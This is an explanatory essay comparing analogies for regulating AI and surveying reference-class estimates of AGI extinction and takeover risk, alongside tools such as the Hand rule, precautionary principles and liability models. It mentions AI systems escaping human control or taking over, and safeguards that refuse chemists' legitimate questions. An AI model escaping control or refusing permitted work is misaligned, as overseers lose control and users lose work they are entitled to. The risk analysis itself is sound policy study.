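# How the choice of comparison hazard shapes conclusions about regulating AI

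## Four comparisons for AI and three decisions that depend on them

Because artificial intelligence (AI) is new, most governments have little experience regulating it, and people who argue about the rules often reason from something the law already covers. They compare AI to nuclear weapons or electricity, for example, and propose similar rules. Each comparison carries assumptions about how likely harm is, who would cause it and who could prevent it. People seldom state these assumptions separately, so two sides can argue at length about licences when their disagreement is about whether AI is more like nuclear weapons or electricity.

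Suppose a company is about to release a general-purpose model that writes software, summarises medical papers and drafts letters. A chemist who tests it finds that it also gives useful advice on making toxins. Four officials read the chemist's report, and each compares the model to something different. The first thinks of earthquakes. Something terrible may happen and nobody can say when, so she wants the government to build a warning system, strengthen hospitals and power grids, and set aside money for relief. The second thinks of a bomb. He wants to stop the release, license the few companies able to build such models and restrict the chips they need. The third thinks of pollution. He worries less about toxins than about millions of unreliable machine-written papers and letters accumulating where people look for information, and he proposes a limit or a charge on the company's output. The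 fourth thinks of a platform like the phone network, which nearly everyone finds useful and a few people abuse. She would allow the release and prosecute anyone who used the model to poison people.

All four could accept every finding in the report and still write four different rules.

### The terms

*Hazard*, a glossary entry from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage to property or the environment, or social and economic disruption. A hazard differs from a risk, which PreventionWeb's *Hazard*, an introductory page on disaster risk, defines as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The same earthquake is therefore a small risk in an empty desert and a large one under a city of brick houses.

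A comparison hazard is a familiar source of harm that someone compares AI to when deciding how to regulate it. The term must be broader than the UN's definition of a hazard, which leaves out armed conflict, because one of the most common comparison hazards for AI is a weapon of war.

A reference class is the set of past cases to which someone assigns a new case, so that the record of those cases can inform a judgement about the new one. It is easy to confuse with a comparison hazard, such as the earthquake in "AI is like an earthquake". Someone who calls AI "the next general-purpose technology after steam and electricity" is putting it in a reference class, and can then look at how steam and electricity turned out.

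Regulators have three decisions to make about a hazard. The first concerns precaution, which means taking costly action to reduce a harm before it happens, even when nobody knows how probable the harm is. Governments can require precaution through what lawyers call ex ante regulation, rules that apply before any harm occurs, such as licences, mandatory tests and safety standards.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has occurred. According to an opinion piece in the Star Tribune, US law requires makers to take "reasonable care" without specifying what to do, and courts judge afterwards whether they spent enough on preventing harm they could have foreseen. Liability also encourages precaution by making carelessness expensive, so people often treat it as a substitute for licences and tests.

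The remaining decision is about monitoring, which means systematically observing a hazard, its sources or the harm it does. Examples include measuring earthquakes with a seismograph and counting fuel rods during an inspection.

A hazard may involve an externality, which is a cost that an activity imposes on people who are not party to it, as when a tannery pollutes the water of a town downstream. It may also involve a dual-use technology, which people can use for both beneficial and harmful purposes.

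### What each comparison picks out

The natural-hazard comparison draws attention to sudden, large-scale harm that nobody intends and nobody can date in advance. Its most important user is the Chinese state. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) notes that a national emergency plan of February 2025 put AI security on the same monitoring list as earthquakes and infectious diseases. A standards committee has since issued guidelines for generative AI that use China's four phases of disaster management: prevention, early warning, rescue and reconstruction. However, the plan itself, published by Xinhua as *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*, sorts emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health and public security, and names AI under none of them. It mentions AI only among the things to monitor, along with food safety and unusual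 movements in finance. Three days after the plan came out, the Politburo, the top 24 officials of the Communist Party, held a study session that grouped AI risks with disaster prevention but also with food and drug safety, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Chinese planners seem to have borrowed the methods of disaster management without committing themselves to the view that nobody is responsible for AI harm.

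The weapon comparison emphasizes catastrophic harm, a small number of capable makers and a dependence on scarce materials. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told an interviewer in January 2026 that sending advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). Scholars use the comparison heavily too. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw explicitly on nuclear history or institutions for lessons about AI. These works are mostly more careful than Amodei about which part of AI corresponds to which part of a bomb. In this literature, chips correspond to fissile material, which a state needs to make the weapon, rather than to the weapon itself.

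"Nuclear" is an ambiguous word in these debates, though. As Hatz shows, some authors take it to mean weapons, and draw on deterrence, non-proliferation treaties and international inspectors. Others take it to mean power stations, and draw on safety regulators, incident reports and a special liability law under which the plant's operator must carry insurance and pays up to a fixed limit. "Nuclear-style liability" for AI is borrowed from power stations, since weapons law barely covers compensation. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2021) used both senses in arguing that governments would still have to regulate nuclear weapons even if every nuclear power plant were perfectly clean and safe, and that in the same way good uses of AI do not cancel the bad ones. The confusion has some basis in history, since a single American agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, oversaw both bombs and civilian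 reactors from 1946 until Congress split it up in 1974. In what follows, the comparison hazard is the weapon.

Comparing AI to a pollutant focuses attention on externalities, here harms that are small at each source, add up over time and fall largely on people who had no say in them. Caroline Baxter developed the comparison at length in *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?* (Just Security, March 2026). The first fully synthetic plastic dates from 1907, but scientists began to notice plastic debris in the open ocean only in 1972, when plastic was already in widespread use. Baxter fears the same sequence for AI and wants rules in place before the technology is as deeply embedded. Other writers apply the idea to information. Nerlich (2024), who studies the metaphors people use for science, collected examples that include "knowledge pollution", a contaminated scientific literature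 and, from the linguist Emily Bender, an oil spill into the information ecosystem.

AI also pollutes literally, because data centres use a great deal of electricity and water. This is a separate subject from harms such as those to mental health, though Baxter's essay mentions it in passing beside them and many discussions conflate the two. Environmental law already regulates emissions from gas turbines, including those that power data centres. The pollution analogy is needed only for harms that no such law covers, such as a slow decline in the reliability of what people read.

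The platform comparison emphasizes that AI is general-purpose. Students, accountants and fraudsters can all use the same model, and what it does depends mostly on who is using it. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, a 2025 paper, lists generality and adaptability among the features of generative AI that call for different policies from those written for predictive systems, such as software that scores loan applicants. People who make this comparison tend to want rules for how AI is used and few rules for the technology itself. An opinion piece in The Spectator Australia argues that regulating electricity sector by sector worked better than a hypothetical Department of Electricity would have, and cites the Atomic Energy Commission as the example to avoid. The comparison also arises in law, in a narrower form. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications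 Decency Act of 1996 shields websites from liability for what their users post. If courts see a chatbot as a kind of search engine, its maker will probably share that protection, as The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* explains. If they see it as a producer of content, the maker is exposed to liability, possibly for a great deal of money.

### Why these four, out of so many

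There is no shortage of alternatives. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, collected 55 of them in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. He sorts them into five groups, according to whether they concern:

- what AI is (a brain, an alien, a trick);
- how it works (an evolutionary process, a stochastic parrot);
- how people stand in relation to it (a tool, an animal, a slave);
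- what people use it for (a judge, a weapon, the new electricity);
- what side effects it has (a pollutant, a source of unforeseen risks).

Maas therefore groups weapons and electricity together under use and puts pollution under impact, with two entries to separate AI's energy use from its "toxic" effect on online information. Earthquakes and floods are not on the list, which is a little surprising given Chinese practice, though China's national emergency plan is more recent than the list. The nearest entry is the "algorithmic black swan", a label for rare and diffuse disasters that markets are unlikely to prevent.

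Most of the 55 comparisons are of limited help to a regulator with a decision to make. Calling AI a brain or a mirror may be illuminating, but brains and mirrors have no history of licences, lawsuits and inspections to learn from. Maas does not rank the entries, and he holds that a metaphor cannot, in a sense, be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That seems fair for mirrors but is harder to accept for a comparison hazard, which can imply factual claims that are false. Someone who likens AI to a bomb to justify controls on chips, for example, implies that few can build it and that they need the chips to do so.

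"Regulatory Analogies, LLMs, and Generative AI", a 2024 essay by Rutgers law professor Ellen Goodman, uses a shorter list: nuclear weapons, consumer products, pharmaceuticals and environmental pollution. According to the abstract, she concludes that AI law will have to borrow from many precedents without committing to one. Nuclear weapons and pollution are described above. Consumer products and drugs are also serious candidates, and the drug comparison has had many supporters, who want an agency to approve AI models before release as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. Carpenter (2024), writing about that proposal, complained that people had applied the FDA model to AI through "vague metaphors", which he thought understandable early in a debate but a poor basis for an actual regulatory system. With both drugs and consumer products, an identifiable maker sells to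 a customer who bears most of the risk. That fits a chatbot that gives its user bad medical advice, but it fits less well when the victim never used the product.

Makrehchi (2025) offers a shorter list than Goodman's. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, he compares AI to nuclear technology, the Industrial Revolution and fifty years of computing, and argues that all three comparisons hold at once. He takes safety cases and export controls from the nuclear comparison, and retraining and competition policy from the industrial one. But the Industrial Revolution and the fifty years of computing are eras of economic change with mixed good and bad effects, and it is hard to derive a liability rule from them.

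The earthquake, the weapon, the pollutant and the platform are useful to compare because they differ widely on questions a regulator has to settle, including who causes the harm. Nobody causes an earthquake. A government or a terrorist group uses a weapon on purpose, whereas a polluter does harm as a by-product of some other activity. On a platform, the person who causes the harm is usually a user the operator has never met.

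The hazards differ just as much in their number of sources. A handful of states have nuclear weapons, while plastic waste comes from almost every household. For AI, the number depends on whether one counts developers or users. Few companies train the most capable models, which makes AI look like weapons manufacture, but very many people use those models, which makes it look like traffic fumes or the telephone. Supporters of the weapon comparison and supporters of the platform comparison disagree partly because the former count developers and the latter count users.

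The four hazards also differ in their benefits. A government that could abolish earthquakes would do so and lose nothing. Nuclear weapons provide deterrence, which their owners take seriously, but only a few states get that benefit. Plastic pollution comes from goods that people want, so the sensible aim is to reduce it rather than eliminate it. Platforms exist for their benefits, and a rule that shut one down to stop fraudsters would do far more harm than the fraud. Weapons and platforms differ in how their good and harmful uses weigh against each other, and in whether a regulator can restrict the harmful uses without losing the good ones. Dual use alone does not separate them, since fission produces electricity as well as weapons, and Hatz finds that scholars often cite dual use as a reason for comparing AI to nuclear weapons.

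The table shows the rule each comparison tends to suggest for each decision. The entries depend mainly on who can act on the hazard and what an observer can see of it.

| Comparison hazard | Precaution | Liability | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural hazard | Strengthen what it could hit; prepare the response | Small role; relief funds and disaster insurance instead | Warning signs, with graded alerts |
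| Engineered weapon | Restrict who can build it and the inputs they need | Small role; the damage exceeds what anyone could pay | Makers and materials, through inspection |
| Diffuse pollutant | Limit or charge for output at every source | Weak where nobody can trace harm to a source | Levels in the environment, as well as the sources |
| Dual-use platform | Few rules for the technology, more for risky uses | Mainly on the user who does harm; operator often shielded | Patterns of use and reports of abuse |

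## How a reference class produces an estimate of risk

How much precaution AI deserves depends partly on how likely it is to do serious harm. People usually estimate that likelihood by finding a set of past cases and counting how often things went wrong. Calling AI a bomb or a pollutant does not provide such an estimate.

An official might want to estimate the chance that a disaster will kill a tenth of humanity in the next 25 years. She could use the wars, famines, epidemics and natural disasters since 1500 as her reference class. Wikipedia's lists include eleven that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, all of them wars, famines or epidemics. That is a chance of about 2% in any year. Bigger disasters are rarer, roughly in proportion to the share of people they kill, so one that kills 10% should happen about a tenth as often. Its chance is therefore about 0.2% a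 year, or about 5% over 25 years.

So far she has only done arithmetic, and her data are patchy. The lists show a burst of catastrophes between 1850 and 1950 that is probably due in part to better record-keeping. Next she has to adjust the base rate for AI. AI can copy itself, as a virus does, and its copies can work together, as soldiers do, which gives her reasons to go above the base rate. But people have invented a great many technologies, and none has yet caused a disaster on this scale by itself, which is a reason to stay near it. If she adds ten percentage points, her estimate becomes 15%, and two thirds of that comes from her adjustment.

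### One case, many classes

Her choice of class was a judgement too. She could have counted inventions, or species that met a cleverer competitor, instead of disasters, and started from a very different number. The logician John Venn raised this difficulty in 1866, and philosophers now call it the reference class problem. A single case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the frequencies alone do not determine which class to use.

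Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate it with a puzzle about a rodeo, in a version by the philosopher Renée Bolinger. A thousand people attended and only ten paid. Ten of those present were Boy Scouts, of whom nine paid, and three were Canadians, of whom two paid. Alfred is a Canadian former scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if he counts as a member of the crowd, 10% if he counts as a scout and 33% if he counts as a Canadian. (The figures contain a slip. Nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven payers where there were only ten, so Alfred, the one person who was both, must have paid. With eleven payers the puzzle works.)

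The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible advice for a life insurer with a million customers, but it does not help with Alfred. The narrowest class he belongs to contains only him, and neither "scouts" nor "Canadians" counts as the narrower class, because neither lies inside the other. Superhuman AI, which has no past cases, is in the same position.

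Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that treating a probability as a degree of belief instead of a frequency does not avoid the problem, and that every major interpretation of probability has its own version of it. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) concludes that, whatever we take probabilities to be, we still have to work out which objective considerations should constrain our beliefs. An official who wants to base her beliefs about AI on evidence therefore still has to decide which evidence to use.

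The problem eases when someone makes many predictions of the same kind. Roth and Tolbert give the example of a hospital that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted. If two models disagree about a large group of patients, the hospital can check what happened to that group, find out which model was wrong and correct it. Two models that both fit the data therefore cannot keep disagreeing widely. Many AI harms, including bad medical advice and fraud, recur often enough that a regulator could estimate their rates much as an insurer does. Human extinction could happen only once, so the problem does not ease when estimating its risk.

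### When a resemblance counts as evidence

Anyone who says that one reference class suits AI better than another is arguing by analogy. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Bartha 2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the general form of such arguments. A source resembles a target in some known respects and has a further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid used this kind of argument to suggest that other planets might be inhabited, because they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as the Earth does, and several have moons.

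John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance adds some probability to the conclusion unless we know it to be irrelevant. Simply counting the similarities and subtracting the differences goes further than Mill and justifies absurd conclusions. For example, "has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as" among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but we should not infer from this similarity that line segments of the same length do too.

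The philosopher Mary Hesse set stricter conditions in 1966. The source and target must share observable properties, and in the source those properties must be causally connected with the feature that the argument carries over. No essential part of that causal connection may have been shown to fail in the target. Bartha thinks the requirement of observable similarity is too narrow, since physicists have argued successfully from shared equations alone. He thinks the causal condition is broadly right but a little too strict. Without needing a causal theory, Benjamin Franklin correctly predicted in 1749 that metal points would attract lightning, because they attracted the electricity in his laboratory and lightning resembled that electricity in a dozen other ways. Bartha's own account, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *By Parallel Reasoning* summarizes, requires the arguer to identify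 a prior association between features of the source, show that it could generalize, and say which features are critical.

Courts apply something like these conditions, and three old British cases show how a single difference can defeat an analogy. In 1932 the House of Lords held a ginger-beer maker liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in the bottle. The maker could foresee the harm, and the customer had no chance to examine the drink first. Another court later extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. But a worker injured by a defective crane lost his case, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. A crane resembles a lift much more than a bottle of ginger beer does, but that resemblance had no bearing on why the ginger-beer maker owed a duty.

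Bartha also distinguishes between showing that a conclusion is probable to some degree and showing that it deserves investigation. Joseph Priestley did the second in 1769, when he argued by analogy with gravity that electrical force might follow an inverse-square law. Converting one kind of support into the other is hard. An analogy between AI and a newly arrived species might therefore justify research into loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it, without supporting any particular estimate of its probability.

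### Freitas-Groff's estimates for AI

Some people still want the risk expressed as a percentage. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a 2023 document he describes as rough, Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for what might happen after the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people across most intellectual tasks. He starts with reference classes because, he says, research finds that the best forecasters typically begin from a base rate and then adjust it.

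Within each class he made several estimates and averaged them using both the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) and the geometric mean of their odds. The geometric mean in effect averages orders of magnitude, so 10% and 0.001% average to about 0.1% instead of 5%. The table gives his figures for extinction within fifty years.

| Reference class | What he estimated | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Highest estimate |
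|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Share of other species that die out | 6.7% | 0.5% | 67% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | Chance of extinction, given none so far | 3.9% | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% | 0.06% | 58.5% |
| AI systems to date | Chance of an incident that kills 8 billion | 0.07% | 0.14% | 0.10% |
| Other extinction threats | Chance of extinction from asteroids, bioterrorism and so on | 0.005% | 0.0004% | 0.06% |

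He pooled the classes and got an arithmetic mean of about 4% and a geometric mean of about 0.03%. His estimates of the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted the classes.

The rows vary widely in quality. The one on AI systems to date extrapolates from a handful of deadly incidents to the death of everyone, using statistical curves that, as Freitas-Groff admits, do not fit the data. Its geometric mean is higher than its highest estimate, which is impossible for an average, so the calculation contains an error. Freitas-Groff also has little faith in the product class. Over half of car models face a recall within fifty years, but a recall is much less serious than a catastrophe, and the recall rate can rise because society has become more careful as well as because cars have become more dangerous.

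The inventions row is better, but it also shows the reference class problem. No invention has yet caused human extinction, so the observed frequency is zero, which is too confident an estimate from a short record. Freitas-Groff uses the Jeffreys prior, a standard statistical starting point that in effect adds half an extinction and half a safe outcome to the count. After *n* safe inventions, the estimated chance of extinction from the next one is 0.5 / (*n* + 1). In his ten-year version he counts ten kinds of invention that might have looked threatening to people at the time, which gives 0.5 / 11, or 4.5%. Counting 91 separate inventions instead gives 0.5 / 92, or about 0.5%. Dividing the same history differently changes the estimate more than eightfold. The record also rules out little, since even if each of the ten kinds had carried a 37% chance of extinction, there would have been a 1%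 chance of getting through all ten.

Most of the concern comes from the reference class that compares AGI to a new species. About half of all species of very large animals (megafauna) died out after humans reached them, so if AGI affects humans as humans affected megafauna, the starting estimate of the risk is 50%. But other clever animals have caused no extinctions that Freitas-Groff knows of, so he also divides the figure by the eight species of great ape, which gives about 6%, and by some 450 species of primate, which gives about 0.1%. He also puts half his weight on the possibility that AI would change the world no faster than a biological species does, in which case almost nothing would happen within fifty years.

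Hesse's causal condition is a good test of this class. Humans wiped out other animals largely through hunting, disease and the loss of habitat, and a machine would not need to hunt people for food. Freitas-Groff replies that these are all ways in which a species expands without regard for its neighbours, and that AI might do the same. This reply is fair if AI would seek resources and disregard people, but sceptics deny this, and the animal extinctions cannot settle the question. The record is more informative about the effect of a sudden arrival. Between 62% and 80% of megafauna died out in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived abruptly, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had lived alongside humans for much longer. Someone who expects AI to improve gradually, with time for people to adapt, has a reason to start from the lower figures.

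The estimate depends on the choice of outcome as well as the choice of reference class. Freitas-Groff also estimated the share of humanity's resources that AGI might come to control, from records such as the share of land that humans use (half) and the share of American GDP that governments spend (44%). His estimates ranged from 5% to 60%. A share of resources is not a probability of disaster, and a world in which AI runs much of the economy might be very good. Still, he was surprised that the same method made takeover look so much more likely than extinction, and a regulator who asks only about extinction would overlook takeover.

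### The objection that no class fits

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject reference-class estimates of AI extinction risk as a guide to policy. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction from AI is "an event like no other" and so has no reference class. They accept that the usefulness of past cases is a matter of degree. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to future ones. An insurer's estimate of the risk of a car crash might vary by 20% depending on the data used, which is good enough for selling insurance. Political events such as a country's exit from the euro are harder to predict, though skilled forecasters have had some success with them. They consider AI extinction far harder to estimate than any of these, because animal extinctions and industrial revolutions provide no evidence about whether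 anyone can build superintelligent AI or will lose control of it.

They also argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, especially when the restriction burdens some people more than others, as a ban on openly released models would burden the people who use them. In their view, reasonable people don't have to accept a forecaster's feeling that the risk is about 10% as a justification.

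I think the first argument is right about the numbers in the table and goes too far in what it takes from them.

If fit is a matter of degree, a poor fit is a reason to have less confidence in an estimate, whether the estimate is low or high. A reader made this point in a comment on the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and the reader objected that they can hardly be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Their answer is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That is a respectable principle, but it is the political argument again, and someone who thinks developers are imposing a risk on everybody else will put the burden on the developers.

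Another reader noted that, in every reference class, the probability of disaster depends on what people do to prevent it. It is easy to say what risk an asteroid would pose if nobody acted, but harder for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful, and there is no obvious line between the two kinds of work. Past records also reflect prevention. In Freitas-Groff's data, only 1.35% of approved drugs leave the market for safety reasons, but regulators had already screened those drugs, so the low rate is not evidence that screening is unnecessary.

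### Weights, averages and ranges

One reply to the objection is to use several imperfect classes and weight them by how well each seems to fit. Freitas-Groff does this, giving the most weight to newly capable species and the next most to other extinction threats, and he invites readers to try their own weights. The result depends heavily on the weights chosen. The table below pools three of his arithmetic means: 6.7% for species, 3.9% for inventions and 0.005% for other threats. In the first row, the ordinary average is 0.6 × 6.7% + 0.2 × 3.9% + 0.2 × 0.005%, or 4.8%.

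| Weight on species / inventions / other threats | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 60% / 20% / 20% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 20% / 20% / 60% | 2.1% | 0.08% |
| 5% / 5% / 90% | 0.5% | 0.01% |

The pooled estimate falls from about 1 in 20 to 1 in 10,000 with the same three inputs, partly because of the weights and partly because of the averaging method. If a weight expresses how likely a class is to be the right one, the arithmetic mean follows from probability theory. The geometric mean makes more sense if the classes are all noisy estimates of the same quantity. With the arithmetic mean, the class with the highest estimate dominates. Anyone who gives the species class a 10% weight must accept a risk of at least 0.67%, however low the other estimates are. Two people who disagree about the total would therefore do better to argue about whether the species class deserves that weight.

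Forecasters cannot learn from experience how much weight to give each reference class, because a habit of overstating tiny risks is practically undetectable in a track record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is just as good but never goes below 1%. To be fairly sure of telling them apart by a standard scoring rule, one would need to compare around a hundred million forecasts.

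Another reply is to report a range of estimates instead of a single number. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, puts the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, but he warns that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude and prefers to show the whole distribution. Freitas-Groff likewise treats the spread as informative. Critics complain that forecasters play "reference class tennis", answering each proposed class with a rival one, and he concedes that there are many to choose from. But comparing the classes shows what each side has to rely on. Among his classes, only the human record with megafauna supports an extinction risk well above 10%, while a risk as low as 1 in 10,000 requires giving that record very little weight.

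The range can help sort proposals, although the true risk could fall outside it if all the classes are bad ones. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A duty to report serious AI incidents might well pass that test, because it would cost little and would help with ordinary harms too. A halt to AI development would not pass. Anyone who proposes one because the risk is 1 in 6 should be ready to explain why AI is more like the arrival of the first humans in Australia than like the last ninety inventions.

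## How a hazard's features determine precaution, liability and monitoring

To decide what the rule should be, an official needs to know the probability of harm, what a precaution would cost, whether whoever creates the danger would have to pay for the damage, and what she could observe before it was too late. Lawyers and economists have general rules for all of this, several of which can be written as formulas. The same formulas apply to an earthquake and a chatbot, and the four comparisons lead to different answers because the numbers entered into the formulas differ.

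### Weighing the cost of a precaution

On the afternoon of 4 January 1944, six barges broke loose from a pier in Manhattan and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in one of them, the *Anna C*. Two tugs with pumps were near enough to keep the barge afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and nobody noticed the leak. The barge sank with its cargo of flour. The court had to decide whether the owner had been careless to leave it unattended.

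Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, answered that there could be no general rule about attendants, because the owner's duty depends on three quantities. They are the probability *P* that the barge will break away, the loss *L* if she does, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if

*B* < *P* × *L*

The probability of harm, *P*, is higher when a storm threatens or the harbour is busy. The burden of precaution, *B*, includes more than wages, because Hand accepted that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He held that someone should have been aboard during working hours in a crowded wartime harbour, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

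Hand's formula suits a precaution that removes the whole risk. Most precautions remove only part of it, so the sensible comparison is between the cost and the reduction in expected harm:

*B* < *p*₀*L*₀ − *p*₁*L*₁

*p*₀ and *L*₀ are the probability and the loss without the precaution, and *p*₁ and *L*₁ are the same quantities with it. A ban on smoking in a warehouse lowers *p*, while a sprinkler lowers *L*. The rule applies to both in the same way.

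*Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on blame for harm done by AI systems, applies Hand's rule to AI by treating *B* as the cost of a safety architecture, such as content filters or human oversight. American courts apply much the same test to products when they ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. *B* should also include anything the safeguard makes worse, such as chemists being refused answers to legitimate questions, even if the safeguard is free to install.

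### When nobody knows the probability

The Hand rule requires a value for *p*, and sometimes there isn't one. The economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes both distinguished measurable risks, such as those of roulette, from uncertainty that nobody can attach a probability to. Keynes's examples of such uncertainty included the price of copper twenty years ahead. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, suggests that the chance of AI doing horrific harm within fifty years may also be impossible to measure.

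A regulator can often manage without the exact figure. If a rule costs $100m and its benefits lie somewhere between $150m and $5bn, Sunstein points out, she should adopt it, wherever in that range the truth lies. The Hand rule can be rearranged for the same purpose. A precaution that removes a fraction *r* of the risk is worth its cost whenever

*p* > *B* / (*r* × *L*)

Two officials who disagree about whether *p* is 1% or 20% have nothing to argue about if the threshold is 0.1%.

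This fails when the plausible range includes the threshold. One candidate for such cases is the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner imagines a choice between option A, which brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B, which brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people with no idea of the odds would take B. But maximin can also make silly choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of one option worth 7 or 6 and another worth 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first, giving up the chance of 15 to avoid getting 5 instead of 6.

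Gardiner therefore restricts the rule. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006) he adapts conditions from the philosopher John Rawls and recommends maximin only when

- the probabilities are unknown or extremely insecure;
- the people deciding care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have outcomes nobody could accept;
- those outcomes are realistic.

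He thought climate change and genetically modified crops fitted well. The political theorist Jon Elster had earlier made a similar argument about nuclear power. Sunstein observes that the crops and the reactors now look badly dated as examples. This is a reason for some caution about adding AI to the list.

For AI, the second condition is the hard one to meet. Sunstein says that eliminating the worst cases would also eliminate "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". This objection is strong against halting AI development but weak against a test that delays a release by two weeks, so Gardiner's principle supports some precautions against catastrophe much better than others. Sunstein does not reject maximin altogether. Economists often complain that it assumes infinite aversion to risk. He replies that this begs the question, because the complaint only works if the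 probabilities are known. He wants regulators to ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what would be lost by avoiding it.

Official versions of the precautionary principle are looser. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that where damage may be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers and campaigners drew up in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

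Sunstein's best-known criticism, from 2005, is that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything. Regulation also creates risks, so a rule against all possible risks prohibits both an activity and a ban on it. Restricting genetically modified crops, for instance, might deprive very poor people of cheap food. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders reply that hardly anyone holds the principle in that form. Most versions apply only to severe threats, and in the historical cases the dangers of acting and of waiting were seldom equal. The reply seems right, but it means the regulator has to compare the two dangers, using something like the Hand rule with rougher numbers.

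Cautious people can also disagree about which option is the cautious one. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes a lake that may be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might fail, and would in any case harm animals that drink there. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the worst result of adding the chemical is −17, since the lake may die anyway, and the worst result of doing nothing is −12. The maximin rule, which selects the option with the least bad worst result, therefore favors doing nothing. Another rule, minimax regret, selects the option that could fall least far short of the best choice available. Doing nothing could prove worse by 7 and adding the chemical by only 5, so this rule favors adding it. The same dispute arises over a safety measure for AI that might not work and would certainly cost something.

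Irreversible harm gives regulators a separate reason to act early. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein recommends that regulators who know little about such a harm buy an "option", that is, pay now to keep the ability to prevent it later. Requiring developers to be able to withdraw a model would buy such an option. Publishing the model for anyone to download gives up the option, because nobody can recall the copies.

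Other philosophers doubt that missing probabilities justify precaution. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Lara Buchak argues that aversion to risk supports the precautionary principle better than aversion to unknown odds does. If she is right, a good estimate of the probabilities would not remove the case for extra care.

### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

A firm that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to follow the Hand rule even if no regulator requires it. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell worked out when this reason is strong enough. Much of the debate about AI liability still relies on his model.

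A firm spends *x* on care, and the more it spends, the lower the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *L*. Society's total cost is

*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*

and the best level of care is the one that makes this as small as possible. The firm should go on spending until another dollar of care prevents only a dollar of expected harm. The firm's own cost is different. If it has assets *y*, and victims sue with probability *q*, it minimises

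*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*L*, *y*)

where min(*L*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. The two formulas agree only if victims always sue and the firm can always pay. Otherwise it behaves as though the harm were smaller than it is, and takes too little care. Lawyers call a firm that cannot pay for all the harm it may do judgment-proof.

In Shavell's numerical example, the chance of an accident is *e*^(−*x*/10), where *x* is the dollars spent on care, so each extra $10 cuts it by 63%. The parties differ in how much harm they could cause, from $10,000 to $100,000. The most dangerous party should spend $92, which leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident. If it has assets of only $60,000 and victims sue half the time, it acts as though the harm were $30,000. It then spends $80, which is $12 less, and the chance of an accident more than triples to 1 in 3,000.

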